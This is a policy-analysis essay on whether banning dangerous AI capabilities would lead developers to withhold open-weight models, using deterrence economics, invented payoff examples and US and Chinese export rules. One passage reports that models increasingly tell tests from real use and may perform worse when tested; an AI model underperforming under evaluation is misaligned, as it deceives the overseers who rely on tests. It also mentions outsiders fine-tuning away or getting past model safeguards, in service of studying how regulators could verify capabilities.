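# Would banning dangerous AI capabilities push developers from open release to closed programs?

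## What is a capability prohibition, and what makes a model open or closed?

A capability prohibition is a rule that forbids any AI model that can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of how the model is used. For example, a government might forbid models that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Any such rule needs a line, the level of capability at which it begins to apply. A model above the line is prohibited even if nobody is running it and it has never harmed anyone.

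Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and others keep them on private servers. Outsiders can test a downloadable model as much as they like and show when it breaks a capability prohibition, whereas a private model is much harder to check. A prohibition could therefore give developers who fear an accusation a reason to stop publishing, and the public would then learn less about what AI can do. But this may also keep hazardous models away from people who would misuse them, which is presumably a large part of why a government would want the prohibition.

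### Weights and who holds them

An AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful outputs. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) published in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion of them. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also alter it by training it a little further on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

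An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The term "open source", which people often use for such models, usually overstates how open they are, because most developers withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without training code. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, came with both code and data, though its licence still restricts use. These distinctions matter to programmers but make little difference to a capability prohibition, because the weights alone are enough to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, even if the training data might explain why.

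The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Most well-known closed models are hosted, meaning that users send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. Anthropic's Claude 4 works this way. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The customer supplies training examples and can then query the altered model, but OpenAI keeps the weights.

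Other closed models are internal-only, meaning that nobody outside the developer or state program can use them. Bengio and colleagues give Flamingo, a Google model that answers questions about images, as their example of a fully closed model. The example is slightly misleading because Google published a paper describing Flamingo. A developer that wanted to keep a model secret would not publish a paper, and outsiders might then not know the model existed.

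A model can move between these states. A company may use a model internally for some months, then host it, and later publish the weights. Publication is the only one of these steps it cannot reverse. Websites that carry the weights can delete them, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already made a copy keeps it. Theft could also turn a closed model into something close to an open one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, although they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

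### Rules on capability, behaviour and use

A government that wants to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon could adopt three kinds of rule. A rule on use would forbid people to use AI for that purpose. A rule on behaviour would require every model to refuse such requests. A capability prohibition would forbid any model that could help if someone removed its refusals.

The difference between behaviour and capability has already come up in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released them anyway, with additional safeguards. These releases would appear to comply with a rule on behaviour, provided the safeguards hold. Under a prohibition on models capable of "meaningful help to a novice", the safeguards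 would be irrelevant, and compliance would depend on whether the models could give such help, which the companies' tests had not settled.

The distinction partly disappears for open-weight models. A person who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the safeguards away or delete the code that blocks harmful requests, so the developer cannot guarantee how the model will behave in other people's hands. It can only try to ensure that the model lacks the dangerous ability to begin with. A rule written purely about behaviour may therefore affect an open developer much as a capability prohibition would, while a company that hosts its model can satisfy the same rule with filters and monitoring.

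Rules on use differ from capability prohibitions because they bind people and institutions. The United States and China have a rule of sorts on use. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding doesn't limit what models either country can build. An inspector checking compliance would have to look at command procedures, and it would matter little whether the model was openly released or kept closed.

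A capability prohibition is hard to specify because "able to" is vague. The same model may fail a task when asked plainly but succeed with software tools, more computing time per answer, or some fine-tuning. A workable rule therefore has to specify the test as well as the threshold. For example, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that even these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. OpenAI set the thresholds and ran the test itself, but because the weights are public, anyone who doubts the result can try to fine-tune a more capable version.

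### Why a breach is easier to prove against an open model

If a university group suspects that an open-weight model has a prohibited capability, it can download the file, remove the safeguards, run the specified test and publish its method. A sceptical laboratory, perhaps one hired by the developer, can then run the same test on an identical copy. The developer cannot withdraw the group's access or substitute a less dangerous version partway through. Nor can it object that the group tested a different model, because anyone can compare the files. The two sides can still argue about whether the test was a good one.

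Now suppose that the model is hosted. If the group asks it to do the forbidden thing and it refuses, that isn't evidence that it lacks the ability, because a filter or its training may have caused the refusal. The group can try to get around the refusal, but the company can watch these attempts and close the account. Bengio and colleagues observe that flaws are harder to find just by running closed models, and they attribute this to providers' control and monitoring. Providers can also push a fix to every user at once, which is a safety advantage but means that a second laboratory may be unable to test the disputed version a week later.

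If the group gets past a hosted model's safeguards and the model completes the task, that is still good evidence of a breach, at least if someone can repeat the result. Access to fine-tuning also helps, within the limits the company sets. The main problem is interpreting negative results, because a long run of refusals is as consistent with a dangerous model behind good filters as with a harmless one.

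The university group has no access to an internal-only model. Before anyone can inspect one, they have to learn that it exists, get the legal authority to inspect it, and confirm that the model they are shown is the one the complaint is about. An inspector who does all this could do everything the group did with its download, and possibly more, since the developer's training records would also be available. Bengio and colleagues mention giving auditors full access before release as one option for developers. This is a form of structured access, in which people use or inspect a model on terms that a developer or regulator controls, without public release of the weights.

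So the detection gap (the chance of proving a breach if the model is open, minus the chance if it is closed) depends heavily on what inspectors are allowed to do. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 80 per cent for an open model. If regular inspection brings the chance to 60 per cent for a closed model that the developer has declared, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the chance is 10 per cent for an undeclared closed model, the gap is 70 points. A single figure for all closed models would hide this difference.

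Download access makes it easier to prove what a model can do, but tests may understate its capabilities and cannot settle who is at fault for them. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model, whether open or closed, may perform worse in a test than in the field. They also say it is unclear who should be responsible for a model that someone else has modified for harmful purposes. This makes it hard to apply a prohibition to open models in particular, because an outsider might fine-tune in a skill that the published model never had, and the original developer may or may not then be in breach.

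A breach is easier to remedy when the model is closed. A regulator that proves one can order the developer to switch the model off. If the model is open, the regulator can fine the developer and have the main hosting sites take the file down, but other copies will remain in circulation. A government might reasonably prefer closed models because they are easier to stop, even though they are harder to test.

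### Four claims that can fail separately

The complaint that capability prohibitions drive AI out of public view, and that the public is worse off for it, contains four claims.

1. *Breaches are easier to prove against open models.* This is the best supported of the four, since it follows largely from what a download allows. It could still fail in practice if inspectors had routine access to closed models, or if courts refused to accept tests by outsiders.
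2. *Developers respond by closing.* They might do something else. A developer could keep publishing and make the model less dangerous, for instance by removing hazardous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, at some possible cost to useful abilities. Or developers might be closing already for commercial reasons, in which case the prohibition would be getting the blame for something it did not cause.
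3. *Public evidence then falls.* Public evidence means findings about a model that outsiders can produce or check without the developer's permission. Open weights are an obvious source of it, but the most capable models are closed anyway, with the open ones some months behind, so the amount at stake is uncertain.
4. *The loss is large compared with the risk avoided.* Here the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what substitutes already allow. A substitute is any other route to a comparable capability, such as a rival's model, theft or independent development. If a substitute is a click away, withholding one more model buys little safety. Bengio and colleagues add a caution that cuts against relaxing too soon, which is that a series of releases can each look acceptable and still add up to a substantial increase in total risk.

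The fourth claim differs from the others because evidence about incentives cannot settle it. Someone could accept that a prohibition would lead developers to withhold weights and leave the public knowing less, and still consider it a success because the withheld models were the ones it was meant to keep out of circulation. Resolving that disagreement requires estimating the value of the information the public lost and the danger the models posed.

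### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

The question is still hypothetical, at least between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to it. Individual jurisdictions have existing and draft rules that concern model weights, but these two countries have announced no binding limit on model capabilities.

Most of what the United States and China have agreed on AI dates from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly matching statements side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*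 (2026) judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that it ended without a formal AI agreement. An incident channel is useful once something has gone wrong, but it does not commit either government to refrain from building any model.

The nearest thing to a step towards capability limits came on 10 November, in a speech by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US-China dialogue would involve sharing methods of testing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a fuller account, reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models "before their release". A prohibition would need shared tests, since neither country could enforce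 a common limit without a common way of measuring. But practices tied to release could easily miss a model that its developer never means to release. The same account reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails, for fear of losing the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Like the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, this agreement restricts how AI is used, but it is broader. Either army could comply with it while building models of any capability and keeping them secret.

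It is also unclear how firm the agreement is. In *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the Chinese state agency Xinhua reports that Xi spoke more generally, of preventing AI risks and keeping AI always under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it is an aggregator's summary and weak evidence of a limit on capabilities. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

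## Why might a ban lead a developer to withhold its model?

A developer that can build a model above the line can publish the weights, keep the model closed, or not build it. Economists usually analyse such choices with a theory from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more by breaking it than by using their time and money another way. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

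For a developer, the payoff from a prohibited model is the benefit it brings minus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. That chance is higher if the model is open, because outsiders can test it. The prohibition therefore makes publishing less attractive relative to closing, even if the penalty is the same for both. (All this assumes that the rule forbids building the model at all. If closed models stay lawful, the developer has nothing to hide.)

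### Publishing, closing or not building

Suppose a model is worth 60 to its developer if open and 40 if closed, and the penalty for a proven breach is 100. The chance of proving a breach is 0.9 for an open model and 0.3 for a closed one. These numbers and those in the variations below are invented. If the model clearly breaches the ban, the payoffs are as follows.

| Choice | Benefit | Expected penalty | Payoff |
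|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Keep the model closed | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Do not build it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a ban, this developer still builds the model it would otherwise have published, but hides it. Another developer might earn more from a closed model than from an open one, and would then keep its model closed with or without a ban.

Suppose that the government gets better at finding closed models. Once the chance of proof exceeds 0.4, the expected penalty is more than the 40 that the closed model is worth, and publishing still has a payoff of −30, so the developer does best by not building the model. Better detection therefore stops the developer from building a clearly prohibited model, rather than leading it to publish one. That is what the government wanted, but the public still gets no evidence from the model.

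The size of the penalty matters in a similar way. With these numbers, the developer publishes the model despite the ban if the penalty is below about 33, keeps it closed if the penalty is between 33 and 133, and builds nothing if it is higher. A moderate penalty can therefore combine two bad outcomes, since the developer still builds the model but keeps it out of public view.

The example probably overstates how tempting it is to hide. The payoff of 10 is the average of a 70% chance of keeping the full 40 and a 30% chance of paying the penalty and ending up 60 worse off than if the developer had built nothing. A cautious company might turn that gamble down. Becker cited US state-level data on seven serious crimes which suggested that offenders, on balance, liked risk, but there is no obvious reason to think AI companies do too.

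### Heavier penalties and concealment

A government that has trouble detecting closed models might try to compensate with a very large penalty. Becker's theory partly supports this. If offenders are indifferent to risk, they care only about the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so a government can halve the chance and double the penalty without changing anyone's behaviour. Catching people is expensive, whereas a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the state, so the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously.

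That conclusion depends on offenders doing nothing to avoid capture. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) allows them to spend money to lower their chance of being caught, and finds that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) explains that a larger penalty can backfire because, although it deters some people, it gives those who still offend a stronger reason to hide what they did, and society gains nothing from the money they spend on hiding it.

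Closing a model already helps a developer avoid detection. The developer could hide it further by running it on separate machines, telling only a small team about it, and disguising the computing bills. If these measures cost 10 and cut the chance of proof from 0.3 to 0.1, then at a penalty of 100 they raise the payoff from a closed model from 10 to 20. At a penalty of 150, a developer would still gain 15 by building and concealing the model, but would not build it if concealment were impossible. With concealment, the penalty would have to exceed 300, instead of 133, to make not building the best choice.

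The government could also punish the concealment, but Sanchirico doubts that this works very well, because it gives people who still conceal something a reason to hide the concealment too. Sanchirico recommends designing investigations to exploit people's mental limitations and the fragility of conspiracies. Exploiting the fragility of conspiracies seems promising for AI, at least for the largest models, because training one takes a lot of staff, any of whom might talk.

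### Lawful models near a vague line

The model discussed so far is clearly covered by the ban, and many people would not mind if its developer withheld it. The case against a ban is stronger when the developer does not know whether its model is covered, which could happen often because "able to" is so vague.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a regulator who examined the model properly would find that the ban covers it. The expected penalty is now 40 per cent of what it was before, or 36 if the model is open and 12 if it is closed. The payoff is 24 from publishing and 28 from closing, so the developer closes. But if its estimate is right, six out of ten such models are lawful, and the public loses access to those along with the other four.

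If *p* is the chance that the regulator would judge the model to be over the limit, publishing the model is worth 60 − 90*p* and keeping it closed is worth 40 − 30*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third, so the developer publishes if *p* is lower than that and keeps the model closed if it is higher.

Inspections that narrow the detection gap between closed and open models could lead developers to publish doubtful models, though they would never have this effect on a model that everyone agrees is prohibited. If the chance of proof against a closed model rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the developer publishes if *p* is below one half. If it rises to 0.7, the developer publishes if *p* is below two thirds and builds nothing above that.

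*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyses how vague rules affect companies more generally. One of its examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway must decide how much to spend on preventing sparks before it knows how much a court will demand. The chance that the court will let it off gives it less reason to be careful than it would have under a clear rule. But each extra precaution raises that chance, which gives it a reason to be more careful than the law intends. Either effect can be stronger. All else equal, excessive caution is most likely when even a slight breach brings a large penalty. If offenders pay only for the harm they cause beyond the permitted amount, this incentive to be overcautious disappears.

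The penalty of 100 in the example encourages excessive caution because it is the same for a model barely over the line as for one far over it. If the penalty for a narrow breach were 50 instead, the developer would publish until *p* reached two thirds. But some of the models it published would turn out to be slightly over the line, and nobody could take the weights back.

A railway that wants to be safer has to start fewer fires. An AI developer could similarly train a less capable model, but it could also close the model, which leaves the capability unchanged and makes a breach harder to prove. An overcautious railway at least protects some fields, but a developer that closes a lawful model out of caution withholds one that the government did not want to stop.

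*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) finds that legal vagueness harms companies when larger departures from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. Open models would probably face this kind of enforcement, since outside testers have limited time and would presumably start with the models that look most dangerous.

### Removing the capability, staying under a threshold or moving abroad

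A developer that wants to publish could first remove the dangerous capability, such as by filtering the training data. In the original example, the developer gets 10 from hiding a clearly prohibited model and would get 60 from publishing a lawful version that was just as useful, so it should be willing to give up as much as 50, in expense and lost usefulness, to make the model lawful. The prediction that it will withhold the model therefore depends on removal being unreliable, very expensive or very damaging to the model's usefulness. This may be true of some capabilities. For example, it may be hard to make a model bad at one part of biology while keeping it good at the rest, and the regulator might blame the developer if someone fine-tuned the missing skill back in.

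The government might also define the line by a proxy that is easier to measure than the capability itself, such as the amount of computing used in training. A developer could then stay just below the threshold and publish without fear, which removes most of the problem with vague lines. But as training methods improve, a developer may be able to get a dangerous capability with less computing than the threshold allows, while a harmless model that needed more would still be prohibited.

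If only some countries adopt the ban, a developer could move to one that hasn't. Becker's theory allows for this, since whether people commit an offence depends on what else they could do with their resources, and Becker pointed to evidence that offenders switch between crimes. A company outside the countries with the ban could still publish its model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, and people inside those countries could download them unless their governments blocked every copy. A national ban might therefore change where open models come from more than how many there are. Moving is expensive, however, and a company that sells mainly to customers in a country with the ban could still be penalised there.

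### Not running the test

A developer may also benefit from not finding out what its model can do. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause. More firms investigate when disclosure is voluntary, because they can announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones, whereas having to disclose bad results would reduce their sales. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure gives consumers everything the firms know but leads firms to learn less.

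A ban on a capability could discourage testing more than a duty to disclose does. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information always has some value to the firm, even under mandatory disclosure, though it may be worth less than it costs to get. Under a ban, even a free test may leave a developer worse off, because a recorded failure is evidence of a breach.

Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to fail. Suppose a pass would let the developer publish safely and receive 60. A failure would leave a record that raised the chance of proof against a closed model to 0.5, and the developer would then do better to abandon the model and receive nothing. If the chance of failure is 50 per cent, testing is worth 30 on average and closing the model untested is worth 25, so the developer tests. If the chance of failure is 80 per cent, testing is worth only 12 and closing the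 model untested is worth 16, so the developer doesn't test. With these numbers, the developer avoids the test whenever it thinks the chance of failure is above two thirds, which means it skips the tests most likely to find a problem.

This is too optimistic about the other developers, because passing a test may not prove that a model lacks the banned capability. The companies that tested their models for help with biological weapons in 2025 could not rule it out. If a good result does not protect the developer and a bad one can be used to convict it, even a developer that is fairly confident about its model has little reason to test. A developer does have to know roughly what its model is good at in order to sell it, but it can sell a model that is good at chemistry without checking whether that extends to nerve agents.

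Destroying a bad result is much riskier for a company than never producing one. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 for destroying documents about its client Enron, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* points out that the law often cannot punish people for failing to create incriminating evidence, and argues that deterring some kinds of avoidance does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall. For example, harsh penalties for deleting test results might lead companies to run fewer tests.

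Regulators could make testing compulsory, but according to Polinsky and Shavell, they don't know enough to require the right tests. They cite American rules that make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers have to check whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI regulator would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree, since the developer usually has a better idea of which tests its model would fail.

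### Can the regulator treat silence as guilt?

According to a well-known argument, hiding bad news does not work, and if this applies to AI, lawful developers would have good reason to stay open. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. The box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. A sensible buyer will take silence to mean that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer will assume there are exactly six, since a seller with more would have said so. Because buyers always assume the worst, the seller might as well tell them the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion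 about a salesman who can choose which facts about a product to reveal.

Applied to a capability prohibition, the argument starts with the developers of the safest models, who publish to show that they have nothing to hide. The models that remain closed are then more dangerous on average, so closure looks more suspicious, and the developers of the next safest models publish too. This continues until only prohibited models are closed and the regulator knows where to look. Suppose suspicion costs the developer of a closed model 20, through lost customers and repeated investigations. In the example with the vague line, the developer would then never gain by keeping a model closed, so it would publish any model with less than a two-thirds chance of being over the line and build nothing riskier.

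This argument has some force, but several of its assumptions fit AI badly. The most important is that disclosure does the seller no harm. A seller who counts the apples still has them to sell, whereas a developer that publishes its weights gives its product to everyone, including its competitors. Many developers would keep lawful models closed for that reason alone, which makes closure much weaker evidence that a model is over the line. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 are over the line and closed. If 72 of the 90 lawful models are also closed, for commercial reasons, a closed model has only a 12 per cent chance of being over the line, barely more than the 10 per cent chance for a model picked at random. If only 9 of the lawful models were closed, the chance would be 53 per cent. The most capable models are mostly closed already, so the first case seems closer to the truth.

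Uncertainty about who has tested also makes bad results easier to hide. In Grossman's story, the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Polinsky and Shavell show that if some firms have never investigated their products, those with bad results can stay silent and pass for firms that don't know. A developer that avoids testing is therefore hard to tell apart from one that tested and got bad results.

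Milgrom's argument also requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. This condition plausibly holds for a hosted model, since everybody knows that it exists and that its weights are private. But if a developer has never announced an internal-only model, the regulator can't draw any conclusion from the developer's silence, because it doesn't know there is a model to ask about.

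Grossman considers products whose quality is too expensive to verify. The seller can then offer a warranty against something easier to observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who refuses. There is no obvious equivalent for a model with a prohibited capability, because it may sit on a server for years without doing anything an outsider could observe.

If the ban draws a vague line, a developer that hasn't crossed it may not be sure of that. Opening a box of apples settles how many are inside, but releasing a model openly invites other people to argue about whether it is over the line, and the developer might lose. Even when a developer's silence is suspicious, a regulator can do less about it than a buyer can. A buyer who suspects that the box is empty can refuse to pay, but a regulator normally needs proof before it can impose a penalty, so it may be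 able to do no more than investigate.

The argument would be stronger if developers could disclose their models to an inspector instead of to the whole world. A confidential inspection does not give the product away, so a developer that refused one could not claim to be just protecting its sales. It might still say that inspectors could leak its methods, but that is a weaker excuse. A regulator could reasonably be much more suspicious of a developer that turned away inspectors than of one that declined to publish its weights.

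## Does it matter which act the rule forbids?

The developer in the earlier example had a reason to hide its model because the law banned building it. A legislator could instead forbid keeping a dangerous model, offering it to customers, or publishing its weights. These bans could all use the same capability threshold and test, but they would give developers different incentives. For example, a developer that is allowed to build a model but not to publish its weights can openly admit that the model is over the threshold.

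### Training, possession, service and publication

A training ban makes it an offence to create a model above the line. The easiest proof is the finished model, together with evidence of who trained it, though computing bills and staff testimony might be enough if the model has disappeared. The offence is complete once training ends, so deleting the weights does not undo it, and publishing them makes the evidence public. A training ban is also hard to obey, because developers cannot test the finished model until they have trained it, and by then they may already have broken the law. Legislators would probably have to forbid something that developers can measure in advance, such as the amount of computing.

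A possession ban makes it an offence to hold the weights of a model with a banned capability, whoever trained it. A developer that finds the capability in testing can end the breach by deleting the weights. But the ban also applies to everyone who has downloaded the model, including a university group that wants to test it. To prove that the model has the capability, the group would have to hold the weights, which is itself an offence. Unless the law exempts researchers, a possession ban reduces public evidence about dangerous capabilities even if no developer changes its behaviour.

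A service ban stops a developer from letting other people use the model on its servers. Any customer can show that the service exists, but may have to get past the model's refusals to show that it has the forbidden capability. The developer can still use the model internally. Whether it can publish the weights depends on how the law is drafted. If the law doesn't treat a download as a service, a rule meant to reduce danger leaves publishing the weights as the only lawful way to let outsiders use the model.

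A publication ban forbids releasing the weights but does not restrict hosting or internal use. A breach is easy to prove because the file is on a website and anyone can test it.

| Forbidden act | What proves a breach | What stays lawful | Likely push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model and evidence of who trained it, or records of the training | Using a model that someone else trained | Not training, training abroad, or training in secret |
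| Possessing | A copy of the weights and a test of what the model can do | Using a hosted model without holding its weights | Deleting the weights or hiding them |
| Offering as a service | A customer's access and a test that gets past the refusals | Internal use, and perhaps publication | Internal-only use, or publication if the law allows it |
| Publishing the weights | The public file and a test that anyone can run | Hosting and internal use | Keeping the model closed, without needing to hide it |

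A publication ban is meant to close models, whereas a training or possession ban closes them only by encouraging developers to hide them. The public may learn much more under a publication ban, because a developer that obeys it can host its model, report test results and invite auditors in without incriminating itself. A developer hiding its violation of a training ban cannot do any of these things. Counting how many models had stopped being open would not reveal this difference.

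A publication ban has a worse effect on lawful models near a vague line than a ban on building does, because keeping a model closed removes any risk of breaking the publication ban. With the invented numbers used earlier, a developer would withhold a model once it saw a 22 per cent chance that the publication ban covered it, compared with 33 per cent under a ban on building.

### Rules about capability, borders and origin

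The American, Chinese and European rules that come closest to these bans do not forbid anyone to build a model because of what it can do. Two of the main examples are export rules, which restrict moving weights or technology to other countries. A developer that keeps a powerful model at home obeys an export rule however dangerous the model is, so it has no reason to conceal it. Export rules are therefore weak evidence about whether a capability prohibition would drive models into hiding. We can still learn from them how governments draw a line in practice, and whether developers respond when the law treats published and private weights differently. An export rule can also become a publication ban, because people abroad can download anything on the open web, and a government may count publication as an export and refuse permission.

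Bans by country of origin are less relevant to the question. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had shifted towards banning open-weight models by origin and labelling them with it. A Chinese developer could not satisfy such a ban by removing a dangerous capability or submitting to inspection. Its best response might be to disguise the model's origin, or to let someone else adapt and rename it. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, already has more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its own models on Qwen, and anyone enforcing a ban would have to decide whether that model counts as Chinese.

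If the United States banned models based on their origin, the ban would provide evidence about whether a government can keep a published model out of its territory, but almost none about whether developers withhold models because outsiders can test them.

### The American rule that favoured published weights

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Framework). Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), the requirement applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It also covered models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. Companies from 18 allied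 countries and partners could use an exception if they stored the weights securely. The department would normally refuse licences to companies from anywhere else.

Open-weight models were exempt from the licence requirement, however much computing they used, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exemption makes sense in terms of marginal risk, since guarding a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. It also meant that one company could free its competitors from the requirement by publishing the weights of a more powerful model.

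The framework favoured openness, because a developer needed a licence to send weights privately to foreign customers to run on their own machines, but not to publish those weights for everyone. I doubt this changed many decisions, since few companies would give away such an expensive model to avoid some paperwork. They could probably have hosted the model for foreign customers on American servers instead. King & Spalding note that there was no known open-weight model above the threshold when the rule came out, so the main exemption had no immediate beneficiaries.

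There is no record of how developers would have behaved under the framework. It formally took effect on 13 January 2025 but delayed most of its requirements until 15 May, and Cheung and Wang report that the government rescinded it two days before that date. Nothing had replaced it when they wrote in August 2026. They also cite the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who regard uploading weights to Hugging Face as publication under American law, and therefore hard for American regulators to block.

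A later American order restricted a service instead. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin listed the order's withdrawal on 6 July, but even this brief interruption made other suppliers look more attractive. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that Japan was suggesting it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. It also assessed Chinese open models as an alternative, and judged DeepSeek's V4 roughly level with American models released in February and March. A foreign customer that already holds a model's weights can keep using it even if a government orders the developer to cut off access. A service ban may therefore increase demand for open-weight models even while it leads the developer it targets to use its own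 model only at home.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). It proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The announcement excludes AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

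Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the draft thresholds for large models. The core technology of a model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights)
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

A model can meet one of these conditions while falling far short of another. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the computing threshold, but the model's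 size alone would bring it under the controls.

The ranking condition is closer to a capability threshold, but it measures a model against its competitors, so a model could drop out of the top ten without becoming any less dangerous. The condition also depends on somebody testing the leading models, and a model used only inside the company that built it wouldn't appear in a public ranking. This gap matters little for an export rule, because a model that isn't sent abroad isn't an export, but it would matter a lot if a government used the same condition in a ban on building models.

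Rong also describes a more direct attempt to write a capability into law. The rule restricts planning technology for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) if it can break a job into at least 20 subtasks with 80 per cent precision and complete 90 per cent of them. These thresholds are less exact than they look, because a success rate depends heavily on the tasks, and a system that passes on travel bookings might fail on laboratory work.

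The exclusion covers only technology that is already public, so a new open release would still fall under the controls, unlike under the American framework. The ministry's spokesperson explained that open-sourcing AI technology would count as an export but qualify for simplified procedures such as automatic licensing, so companies could usually release as soon as they had filed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) draws the same distinction between past and future releases. Rong's examples are Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both exceed 2 trillion parameters but whose open versions are already public. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model of similar scale, does not get the exclusion. The first release of a successor to Kimi K3 would be a new export.

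The draft treats hosting most leniently. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the controls on large models would not cover serving foreigners through an app, a website or a programming interface, or running a lightweight version on a user's device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

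A Chinese developer with a restricted model would therefore need no export licence to host it from China and probably only a filing to publish it. But it might need a full licence to send the weights privately to a foreign customer. Publication could be the easiest route for a developer whose customers want to run the model themselves, much as it was under the American framework. The draft gives a developer willing to host its model a small additional reason to keep it closed. I doubt either effect is large as long as licences for open release really are automatic.

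Once a release needs a licence, officials can start refusing licences without having to establish that publication is an export. Catherine Thorbecke made a similar point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing was still allowing models to be released but was making clear that it could stop them.

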